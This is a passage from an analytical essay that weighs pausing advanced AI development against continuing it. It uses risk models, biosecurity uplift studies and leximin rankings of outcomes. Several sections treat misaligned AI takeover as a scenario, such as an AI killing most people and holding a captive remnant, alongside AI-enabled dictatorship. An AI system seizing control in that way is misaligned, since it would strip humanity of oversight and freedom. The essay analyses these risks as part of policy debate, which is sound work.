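Some protection comes from existing AI, which MIRI's draft treaty would leave in use. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on vaccines and medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Much of that work could probably continue during a pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to the lab, on top of £100 million from the government, and a pause might leave the companies with less to give.

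It is less clear how AI would prevent a nuclear war. Leaders would have to ask for its advice, trust it and follow it during a crisis, perhaps within minutes. Their rivals would have to believe that the AI wasn't working for the other side. Nuclear-armed states could also reduce the danger without AI, for example by reviewing their own systems for ways an accidental launch could happen. Experts in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* thought such reviews could lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and superforecasters thought 10%. If the experts are right, the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 would fall from 5% to 4%.

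The 2026 survey gives little sign that experts expect advanced AI to prevent many catastrophes. If AI advances rapidly, subtracting the 10% risk of an AI-related catastrophe from the 15% risk from all causes leaves about 5%. If AI advances slowly, experts put the AI-related risk by 2100 at 2% and attribute roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. The total is then about

$$\frac{2\%}{0.30} \approx 6.7\%,$$

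which leaves 4.7% for everything else. The risk that doesn't involve AI is almost the same in both cases, although it should be much lower under rapid progress if AI were good at preventing other disasters. This is only a rough calculation, because medians from different questions don't have to fit together. Some forecasters also thought that AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, so they may have counted as AI-related some disasters that would happen during a pause as well.

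### Whether faster progress would be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more general reason to think that slowing down could be dangerous. If technology has brought humanity to a dangerous stage that only further progress can end, then faster progress shortens the time people are exposed to its risks. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is 9.5% if the stage lasts 100 years and 4.9% if it lasts 50.

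In their model, $\delta_t$ is the risk of existential catastrophe at time $t$, and the chance that humanity avoids one forever is

$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt}.$$

If the risk depends only on the level of technology $A$, we can add it up by level instead of by year:

$$\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $A_0$ is today's level and $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk added there. Faster progress may still make the next few years more dangerous, because risky technologies arrive sooner. If the yearly risk never falls close enough to zero, a catastrophe happens eventually at any speed, so hurrying can't make it more likely. Stopping at today's level makes a catastrophe certain in the end, because the yearly risk then never falls.

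The risk might fall because, as in Jones's model, richer people have more to lose by dying and so spend more on safety. In one simulation, the yearly risk rises from 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of long-term survival in this simulation is about 65%, and a sudden leap that brings technology forward by ten years raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument for building advanced AI quickly depends on how dangerous it is to build and how much other danger it would remove. In this simulation, an AI that moved technology forward by ten years would lower humanity's chance of survival if building it carried more than about a 1.1% risk of extinction. But if advanced AI immediately ended every other danger, it could raise the chance of survival from 65% to nearly 100%, and a risk of up to 35% from building it would be worth taking.

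Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow three main exceptions, all of which could apply to AI:

- **Development itself may be dangerous.** If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed risk, doing the experiments faster makes no difference to the total. If running many at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress increases the total. Never doing the dangerous experiments is safest.
- **Progress may be uneven.** Speeding up dangerous technologies without speeding up protection against them can make things worse. In one of their examples, survival is possible at a slower pace and impossible at a faster one.
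- **Governments may respond badly.** The benefit of getting richer depends on people eventually spending enough on safety. If policy fails badly enough for long enough, slowing down can reduce the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model general stagnation, but during a pause that covers only AI, other technologies could continue to improve. They say their results aren't an argument against regulating risky technologies, and they accept well-targeted measures that do little to slow general progress.

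Bostrom also mentions a simple model by Binder (2021) that weighs the background risk of waiting against the risk of a launch. If people launch after $t$ years, when the launch risk has fallen to $r(t)$, their chance of surviving both is

$$e^{-ht}\,(1 - r(t)).$$

Waiting another year reduces the total risk as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than $h$, the yearly background risk. Suppose the launch risk is 20% now and falls each year by a tenth of what remains. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is in about 29 years, and the total risk is under 4%, compared with 20% for launching now. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best time to launch is in about eight years.

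With the same launch risk and rate of safety progress, the best delay in Bostrom's model is only about eight months, because he counts ordinary deaths from age and disease. If he counted only the risk of pandemics or war, the best delay would be much longer, so most of his case for hurrying comes from ordinary deaths.

### The danger from AI that already exists

Pausing wouldn't remove the AI systems that people already have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk, the median expert thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025. If the experts are right about the increase, a pause would begin at the higher risk, and the chance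 of at least one such epidemic over 50 years would be 53% instead of 14%.

Safeguards could reverse much of this increase. The same experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, falling to 0.4% if AI companies prevent users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Governments could require both safeguards during a pause. But restrictions on a company's own service don't affect models that people have already downloaded. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of advanced biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those considered potentially dangerous were fully open source.

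A high score on a test also doesn't prove that AI can help someone do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety filters to block dangerous questions.

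The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

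The trial doesn't rule out that AI gives substantial help. Only nine people finished the core sequence, far fewer than the researchers had expected, so they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process from start to finish, all of which would make a real attack harder.

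AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This study also used models from 2025, and its 57 participants did no laboratory work.

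Mistakes by the models may have caused some of the laboratory failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. For the DNA assembly task, 60 people requested materials, but only 29 of them used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original results had suggested that 56 people chose correctly and that most of them then failed at the practical work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so they might help novices more. The reanalysis doesn't measure how much, and no randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

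Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* takes a middle position, arguing that AI already lets moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways but can't invent entirely new ones or replace the supplies needed to make them. Defense should therefore focus on stopping pandemics of known viruses, which a pause would not prevent.

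If existing AI is enough to let someone cause a pandemic, more advanced systems could make the outcome better or worse. They could help attackers with the practical steps that novices now find difficult, and help defenders make vaccines. Defenders may be able to put good advice into practice more easily because they have more laboratories, factories and trained staff, but they have to protect billions of people from an attacker who may need to succeed only once.

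## What leximin recommends under each ordering

In the four-state example, we assumed that a partial misaligned takeover was the worst outcome after extinction, and leximin recommended pausing. There are 120 ways to rank the five candidates for second-worst outcome, but the recommendation depends only on which option can lead to the worst of the five.

### The option with the worst candidate loses

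Give each candidate a number, with higher meaning better: $t$ for a partial takeover, $c$ for extreme power concentration, $a$ for authoritarian enforcement, $s$ for stagnation and $n$ for a non-AI catastrophe. Assume that no two numbers are equal, that extinction is worse than all five and fills one place in each list, and that building's good outcome is better than all five. Building's second-worst outcome is then the lower of $t$ and $c$, and pausing's is the lowest of $a$, $s$ and $n$. Leximin recommends pausing if

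$$\min(t, c) < \min(a, s, n)$$

and building if the inequality goes the other way. The option that contains the lowest of the five numbers loses.

Leximin recommends pausing if either outcome of building, a takeover or a dictatorship based on AI, is worse than all three outcomes of pausing. It recommends building if one outcome of pausing is worse than both of those. In the original example, the pandemic was worse than the dictatorship but better than the takeover, so leximin recommended pausing. The recommendation would have been the same even if the dictatorship were mild, because the takeover would still have been the worst of the five outcomes.

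| Worst of the five candidates | Leximin chooses | What the order takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI keeps a captive remnant | Pausing | An AI might kill nearly everyone and hold the rest captive |
| A cruel human rules with advanced AI | Pausing | A sadistic or vengeful person could take power and keep it |
| A worldwide tyranny enforces the pause | Building | The tyranny would be worse than any regime based on advanced AI |
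| Civilization collapses and never recovers | Building | Advanced AI would have prevented the collapse |
| Equally bad dictatorships under both options | The option with the better third-worst outcome | Enforcers could rule as harshly, and for as long, as a dictator with advanced AI |

### Orders that favor pausing

The captive remnant is a strong candidate for the worst outcome because it is bad by all four measures. Among the outcomes of pausing, only a permanent worldwide tyranny or a collapse without recovery could plausibly be worse.

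Some people may think a captive remnant is exactly as bad as extinction. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, allows that the difference between humanity dying out and almost dying out may be one of kind. But he also mentions that perhaps all that matters is how many people ever live, in which case the difference is only one of degree. If someone counts the two as equally bad, building's worst and second-worst outcomes are both as bad as extinction. Leximin still recommends pausing, unless pausing's two worst outcomes are also that bad.

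Defenders of building could reply that a secret project might produce the same captive remnant during a pause. We could add a state where alignment only partly works and the ban fails, so people end up captive whether we build or pause. The condition that Maskin uses to cancel shared extinctions lets us delete this state too. But the takeover in state 2, where the ban holds, remains, so the reply works only if a ban would fail in every plausible state where alignment partly works.

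If a cruel human ruler is the worst of the five outcomes, worse even than extinction, building loses in the first comparison for the same reason. To defend building, someone would have to argue that such a ruler is too implausible to count, or that a pause could lead to one who is just as cruel.

### Orders that favor building

A tyranny that enforces a pause ranks last only if it is worse than both an AI takeover and a dictatorship based on AI. This ranking is hard to justify because a ruler with advanced AI can do everything a ruler without it can do, and is harder to remove. Someone who ranks the pause-enforcing tyranny last must therefore expect building AI to lead to milder rule, perhaps because several countries would have equally good AI and none could dominate the others.

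They must also expect a misaligned AI to treat people fairly well. Bostrom comes close to this when he says the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, because people might survive it. But his remark is about expected years of life, whereas leximin counts captivity separately from milder kinds of survival. This case for building therefore requires a threshold that excludes captivity under an AI but includes a permanent worldwide tyranny without advanced AI, and it is hard to see what evidence would support such a threshold.

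Caplan's suggestion that eternal totalitarianism might be worse than extinction would support the case for building more directly. If such a regime could arise only after a pause, the worst outcomes wouldn't tie, and building would win under ordinary maximin. But this again requires the regime to last forever without the technology that makes such a regime most plausible.

Defenders of building advanced AI have a better case if they point to a collapse without recovery. It could kill more people than an average takeover, in which Greenblatt expects half of humanity to die, and it would leave the survivors poor for as long as humanity lasted. Someone who counts only deaths and poverty could consider it worse than any takeover that leaves most people alive, but someone who cares about freedom probably wouldn't, because the survivors would still run their own lives.

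An ordinary pandemic, from which humanity recovers, can also make pausing rank last, but usually only for those who consider nothing but harm to people now alive. Even they would have to exclude the captive remnant or expect the pandemic to kill nearly as many people.

### Equally bad dictatorships

Suppose the dictatorships in state 3 are equally bad under both options and worse than every other candidate. The lists become:

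| Place | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Extinction | Extinction |
| 2 | Dictatorship | Dictatorship |
| 3 | Partial misaligned takeover | Non-AI catastrophe |
| 4 | Good outcome | Stagnation |

The result now depends on the third-worst outcomes. Leximin recommends pausing if the takeover is worse than the pandemic, and building if the pandemic is worse. If the two were equally bad, leximin would compare the fourth-worst outcomes and recommend building. Only in that comparison could building's good outcome affect the result.

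The two dictatorships could be equally bad if the people who enforce the ban keep advanced AI for themselves, since the same kind of ruler would then appear on both lists. The military exemption could have this effect, and Bostrom thinks it might raise the risk of an AI-assisted coup. Because both dictatorships happen in state 3, Maskin's condition would then also let us delete that state and compare the options in the other three.

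### Outcomes that are almost equally bad

Two dictatorships are unlikely to be exactly equally bad. If one is even slightly worse, leximin ranks the options by their second-worst outcomes, even when their third-worst outcomes differ greatly.

Stefánsson describes a similar problem in a rule that some philosophers propose as a version of the precautionary principle. Under this rule, an official first minimizes the chance of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. He imagines a government deciding whether to order a lockdown during an epidemic. It has defined a catastrophe as $x$ patients in intensive care, and its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most $x - 1$. The economic gain seems large enough to justify staying open. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and says there will be $x$ patients, one more than the others'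 maximum. He might be right, so under the rule no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open.

One response is to treat nearly equal outcomes as ties. Stefánsson argues that using a vague threshold for catastrophe can make choices go round in a circle, and leximin has the same problem. Suppose we count two outcomes as equally bad if their death tolls differ by less than a billion, and consider three options with invented figures:

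| Option | Deaths in the second-worst outcome | Deaths in the third-worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 4.0 billion | None |
| National moratorium | 3.4 billion | 1.1 billion |
| International ban | 2.8 billion | 2.2 billion |

Building ties with the national moratorium on the second-worst outcome and beats it on the third-worst. The moratorium likewise ties with the international ban on the second-worst outcome and beats it on the third-worst. But the ban beats building on the second-worst outcome, because 4.0 billion and 2.8 billion differ by more than a billion. Under leximin, we should therefore choose building over the moratorium, the moratorium over the ban, and the ban over building.

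The circle can't arise with only two options, so a person who compares building with a single kind of pause can safely use a margin. It can arise when governments choose among several kinds of pause, as they would in practice. The rule Stefánsson examines avoids both the circle and the extreme sensitivity, but according to him, it will permit no choice at all in some cases.

He accepts that such a rule may work better in practice than trying to calculate expected values from unknown probabilities. Supporters of leximin can make the same defense, but it is weakest when two outcomes are hard to tell apart, as many of the candidates here are.

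### Disputes within one option

Swapping building's two outcomes in the ranking never changes the result, because the worst of the five outcomes still belongs to the same option. The same is true of rearranging pausing's three outcomes among the places they already hold. The 120 orders therefore reduce to ten patterns, which differ only in which option's outcome is in each place. Building has the worst outcome in four of these patterns, and pausing has it in six.

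Davidson and his critics disagree about whether a human or an AI would be the worse ruler, but leximin can recommend the same choice either way. It recommends pausing if both rulers are worse than anything a pause would cause, and building if a collapse without recovery is worse than both.

The dispute does matter if it moves one of the rulers past an outcome of pausing. Suppose someone ranks the candidates, from worst to best, as pandemic, AI takeover, human ruler, authoritarian enforcement and stagnation. Leximin then recommends building. If Davidson persuades them that the human ruler is slightly worse than the AI, those two swap places and leximin still recommends building. If he persuades them that the human ruler would also be worse than the pandemic, it recommends pausing. The recommendation therefore depends on how bad the human ruler would be compared with the pandemic, which Davidson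 doesn't address.

### How the lists affect the result

The five candidate outcomes can be ordered in 120 ways, and each comes last in 24 of them. Three are outcomes of pausing and two are outcomes of building, so an outcome of pausing comes last in 72 orders and an outcome of building in 48. This difference only reflects how many candidates each option has, so it isn't evidence for building.

Describing the same possibilities in more detail changes the count. If we divide the partial takeover into a captive remnant and comfortable powerlessness, each option has three candidates, and each loses in 360 of the 720 orders. If we instead divide authoritarian enforcement into a national and a worldwide version, and add a war over enforcement, pausing has five candidates to building's two. It then loses in 3,600 of 5,040 orders, or 71%. With $k$ candidates for pausing and $m$ for building, the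 share is always

$$\frac{k}{k + m}.$$

Nobody has learned anything about AI in the meantime. The orderings also aren't equally reasonable. For example, few people who count only harm to those now alive would rank stagnation last.

Adding an outcome to an option's list can lower the worst entry but never raise it, so looking harder for ways that option could go wrong makes it more likely to lose.

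*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of rules for decisions under uncertainty, explains what avoiding this kind of dependence requires. One rule it discusses treats every state as equally likely. An investor who uses this rule can split a state in two according to whether there is life on Mars, which has nothing to do with the investment. Splitting the state doubles its weight, so learning that Mars is lifeless can change the decision. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that if a rule is unaffected by such irrelevant details and meets a few other conditions, its choices can depend only on each option's worst and best outcomes.

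In the four-state example, the worst outcomes tie and building has the better best outcome. A rule of the kind Arrow and Hurwicz describe would therefore either rank the options equal or choose building, and none of the five candidates would affect the result.

### A treaty decision with unequal lists

A 2026 paper shows how an incomplete list can influence an actual assessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues) proposes that people making major decisions about AI should write down what they are deciding, what would follow if they were wrong, and whether they could reverse the decision. It tests the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the second test, heads of government decide whether to sign a treaty that forbids superintelligence.

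The paper lists only human extinction as a consequence of wrongly refusing to sign. For wrongly halting development, it lists losing the economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits of AI, and possibly falling behind countries that don't join. It leaves out secret projects, tyranny, wars over enforcement and disasters that AI could have prevented as consequences of signing, and takeovers that people survive and AI-based dictatorships as consequences of refusing. Given these lists, maximin recommends signing immediately.

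Leximin's recommendation can change each time someone adds a possibility:

| What we add to the list | Deciding outcome of refusing | Deciding outcome of signing | Leximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Extinction | Lost benefits | Signing |
| Secret projects get around the treaty whenever superintelligence is lethal | Good outcome | Lost benefits | Refusing |
| Superintelligence may also take over without killing everyone, and the treaty would prevent this | Partial takeover | Lost benefits | Signing |
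| A disaster that only advanced AI could stop would cause permanent collapse | Partial takeover | Permanent collapse | Refusing, if collapse is worse |

Each row keeps the additions from the rows above it. Someone who stopped after any row would get a definite recommendation, with no sign that the next row would reverse it.

Barrett and colleagues don't use leximin or offer their list as a complete assessment of the treaty. They point out that this framing of the decision leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI systems, such as those caused by human malice or the gradual erosion of institutions, and assumes that countries must decide together and immediately. They add that the book's case for the treaty and its urgency is much less developed than its case for the danger of superintelligence.

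They consider both choices reversible, since a country could withdraw from the treaty or sign it later. But signing later is possible only if nothing irreversible has happened. Withdrawal could also become difficult if the enforcers gained enough power to prevent it. A complete list would include both problems.

Bostrom's paper has the opposite imbalance. It lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire, but in its models a launch can fail in only one way, by killing everyone immediately. Most of the fourteen are too mild to be the second-worst outcome. For example, a pause that comes too early might make people less willing to pause when it would help. But a reader who filled in the lists from this paper alone would have tyranny, war and coups under pausing, and nothing between extinction and success under building. If extinction appeared once in each list, leximin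 would recommend building.

### Who disagrees about what

None of the main participants in this debate uses leximin, so we can only infer how they would rank the candidates. One participant, the mathematician Olle Häggström, criticizes Bostrom's conclusions. His paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept some risk of extinction to continue developing AI.

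| Participant | Likely position (inferred) | Leximin would choose | What the dispute is mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's researchers | Extinction is a serious risk of building but not of a well-run halt | Pausing | Which outcomes are plausible enough to list |
| Forethought's researchers | Permanent rule by an AI or a dictator is the worst candidate | Pausing, unless enforcement could become just as permanent | How long a regime would last |
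| Bostrom, counting only people now alive | A non-AI catastrophe during a pause is the worst candidate | Building, if extinction fills only one place in each list | Values |
| Häggström | Extinction that developers cause without consent is worse than other extinctions | Pausing | Values |
| Thiel | A world state that enforces the pause is the worst candidate | Building | How long a regime would last, and whether it is plausible |
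| Aaronson | A non-AI catastrophe is the worst candidate | Building | Which outcomes are plausible enough to list |

**MIRI.** Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control and misuse of AI as low under a Halt and high under light regulation. A Halt does better on all of their four main risks except harmful lock-in. They admit that people with the power to stop AI could abuse that power for authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and shared enforcement would reduce the danger.

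These ratings describe how much of each risk an approach involves, not which outcome would be worst, and a low rating doesn't mean zero risk. If extinction under a Halt is plausible enough to count, the worst outcomes tie, and MIRI's researchers would have to argue that, aside from extinction, building causes something worse than anything enforcement causes. They could argue this without adopting new values, but they would need evidence that the enforcers' regime would be milder or shorter than one based on advanced AI.

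If Forethought's researchers are right that advanced AI could make a regime permanent, both candidates for the worst outcome of building rank very low on total value, while a dictatorship without advanced AI will probably end at some point. If they are wrong, and AI-based regimes collapse about as often as past ones, a human dictatorship is no longer an obvious candidate for the worst outcome. The case for pausing would then depend more on the AI takeover. Historians and engineers could partly answer how long such regimes would last, unlike the dispute over values.

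MacAskill and Assadi's position doesn't amount to support for a pause. They weigh probabilities, and they reject the strong world government in their example. Someone who shared their fear of permanent regimes but used leximin would favor pausing only if the pause itself couldn't produce such a regime.

Bostrom and Häggström disagree mostly about what counts as bad. Because Bostrom focuses on people now alive, he says that those who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. For someone who will die within a year without new medicine and cares only about living longer, every outcome of pausing is about as bad as extinction, so building is the better choice unless it could lead to something worse than death.

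In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to leaving out future generations and thinks Bostrom pays too little attention to what people want. He says an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, but he gives no survey to support this. Bostrom has replied that concern for existing people may be only one part of a more plausible moral view, and that it makes sense to work out what each part implies separately. Häggström had anticipated such a reply, saying that Bostrom is still responsible for the part he chose to publish first.

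Counting future generations can move the worst candidate from pausing to building, though someone who found permanent collapse plausible might still choose building.

Häggström's argument about consent is harder to fit into a ranking of outcomes. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would effectively ban any large project, so he calls for consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

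Leximin can take consent into account only if the way an outcome comes about affects how bad it is. Someone might think extinction is worse if a company causes it by taking a risk that people never agreed to than if a pandemic causes it. The two extinctions would then no longer tie, and leximin would recommend pausing without comparing the second-worst outcomes. But a global ban also imposes risks on people who may not have agreed to it, including patients who might die waiting for a cure. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want AI development to slow down. This supports a slower pace, but it doesn't show that most people worldwide would accept a ban lasting decades.

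**Critics of a pause.** Aaronson would not halt AI if continuing carried less than a 2% chance of extinction, a threshold he calls his Faust parameter. His reason is that many other things threaten humanity, and AI might save us from them. The 2% is irrelevant under leximin, but his reason matters because it means pausing could also lead to extinction and other disasters. To change his position under leximin, someone would have to show that AI wouldn't prevent those disasters, or that building it leads to something worse.

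In his reply to Aaronson, Häggström says he thinks the current risk is at least 10% and that companies should have to prove it is small. He also warns against applying a limit like 2% to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving $r$ releases would be $0.98^r$, which falls below half after 35 releases.

Someone who shares Thiel's worry needs evidence that inspectors could turn into a world government that nobody could later remove. If the regime would fall within a few decades, it would probably be less bad than an AI takeover, and leximin would no longer favor building for that reason.
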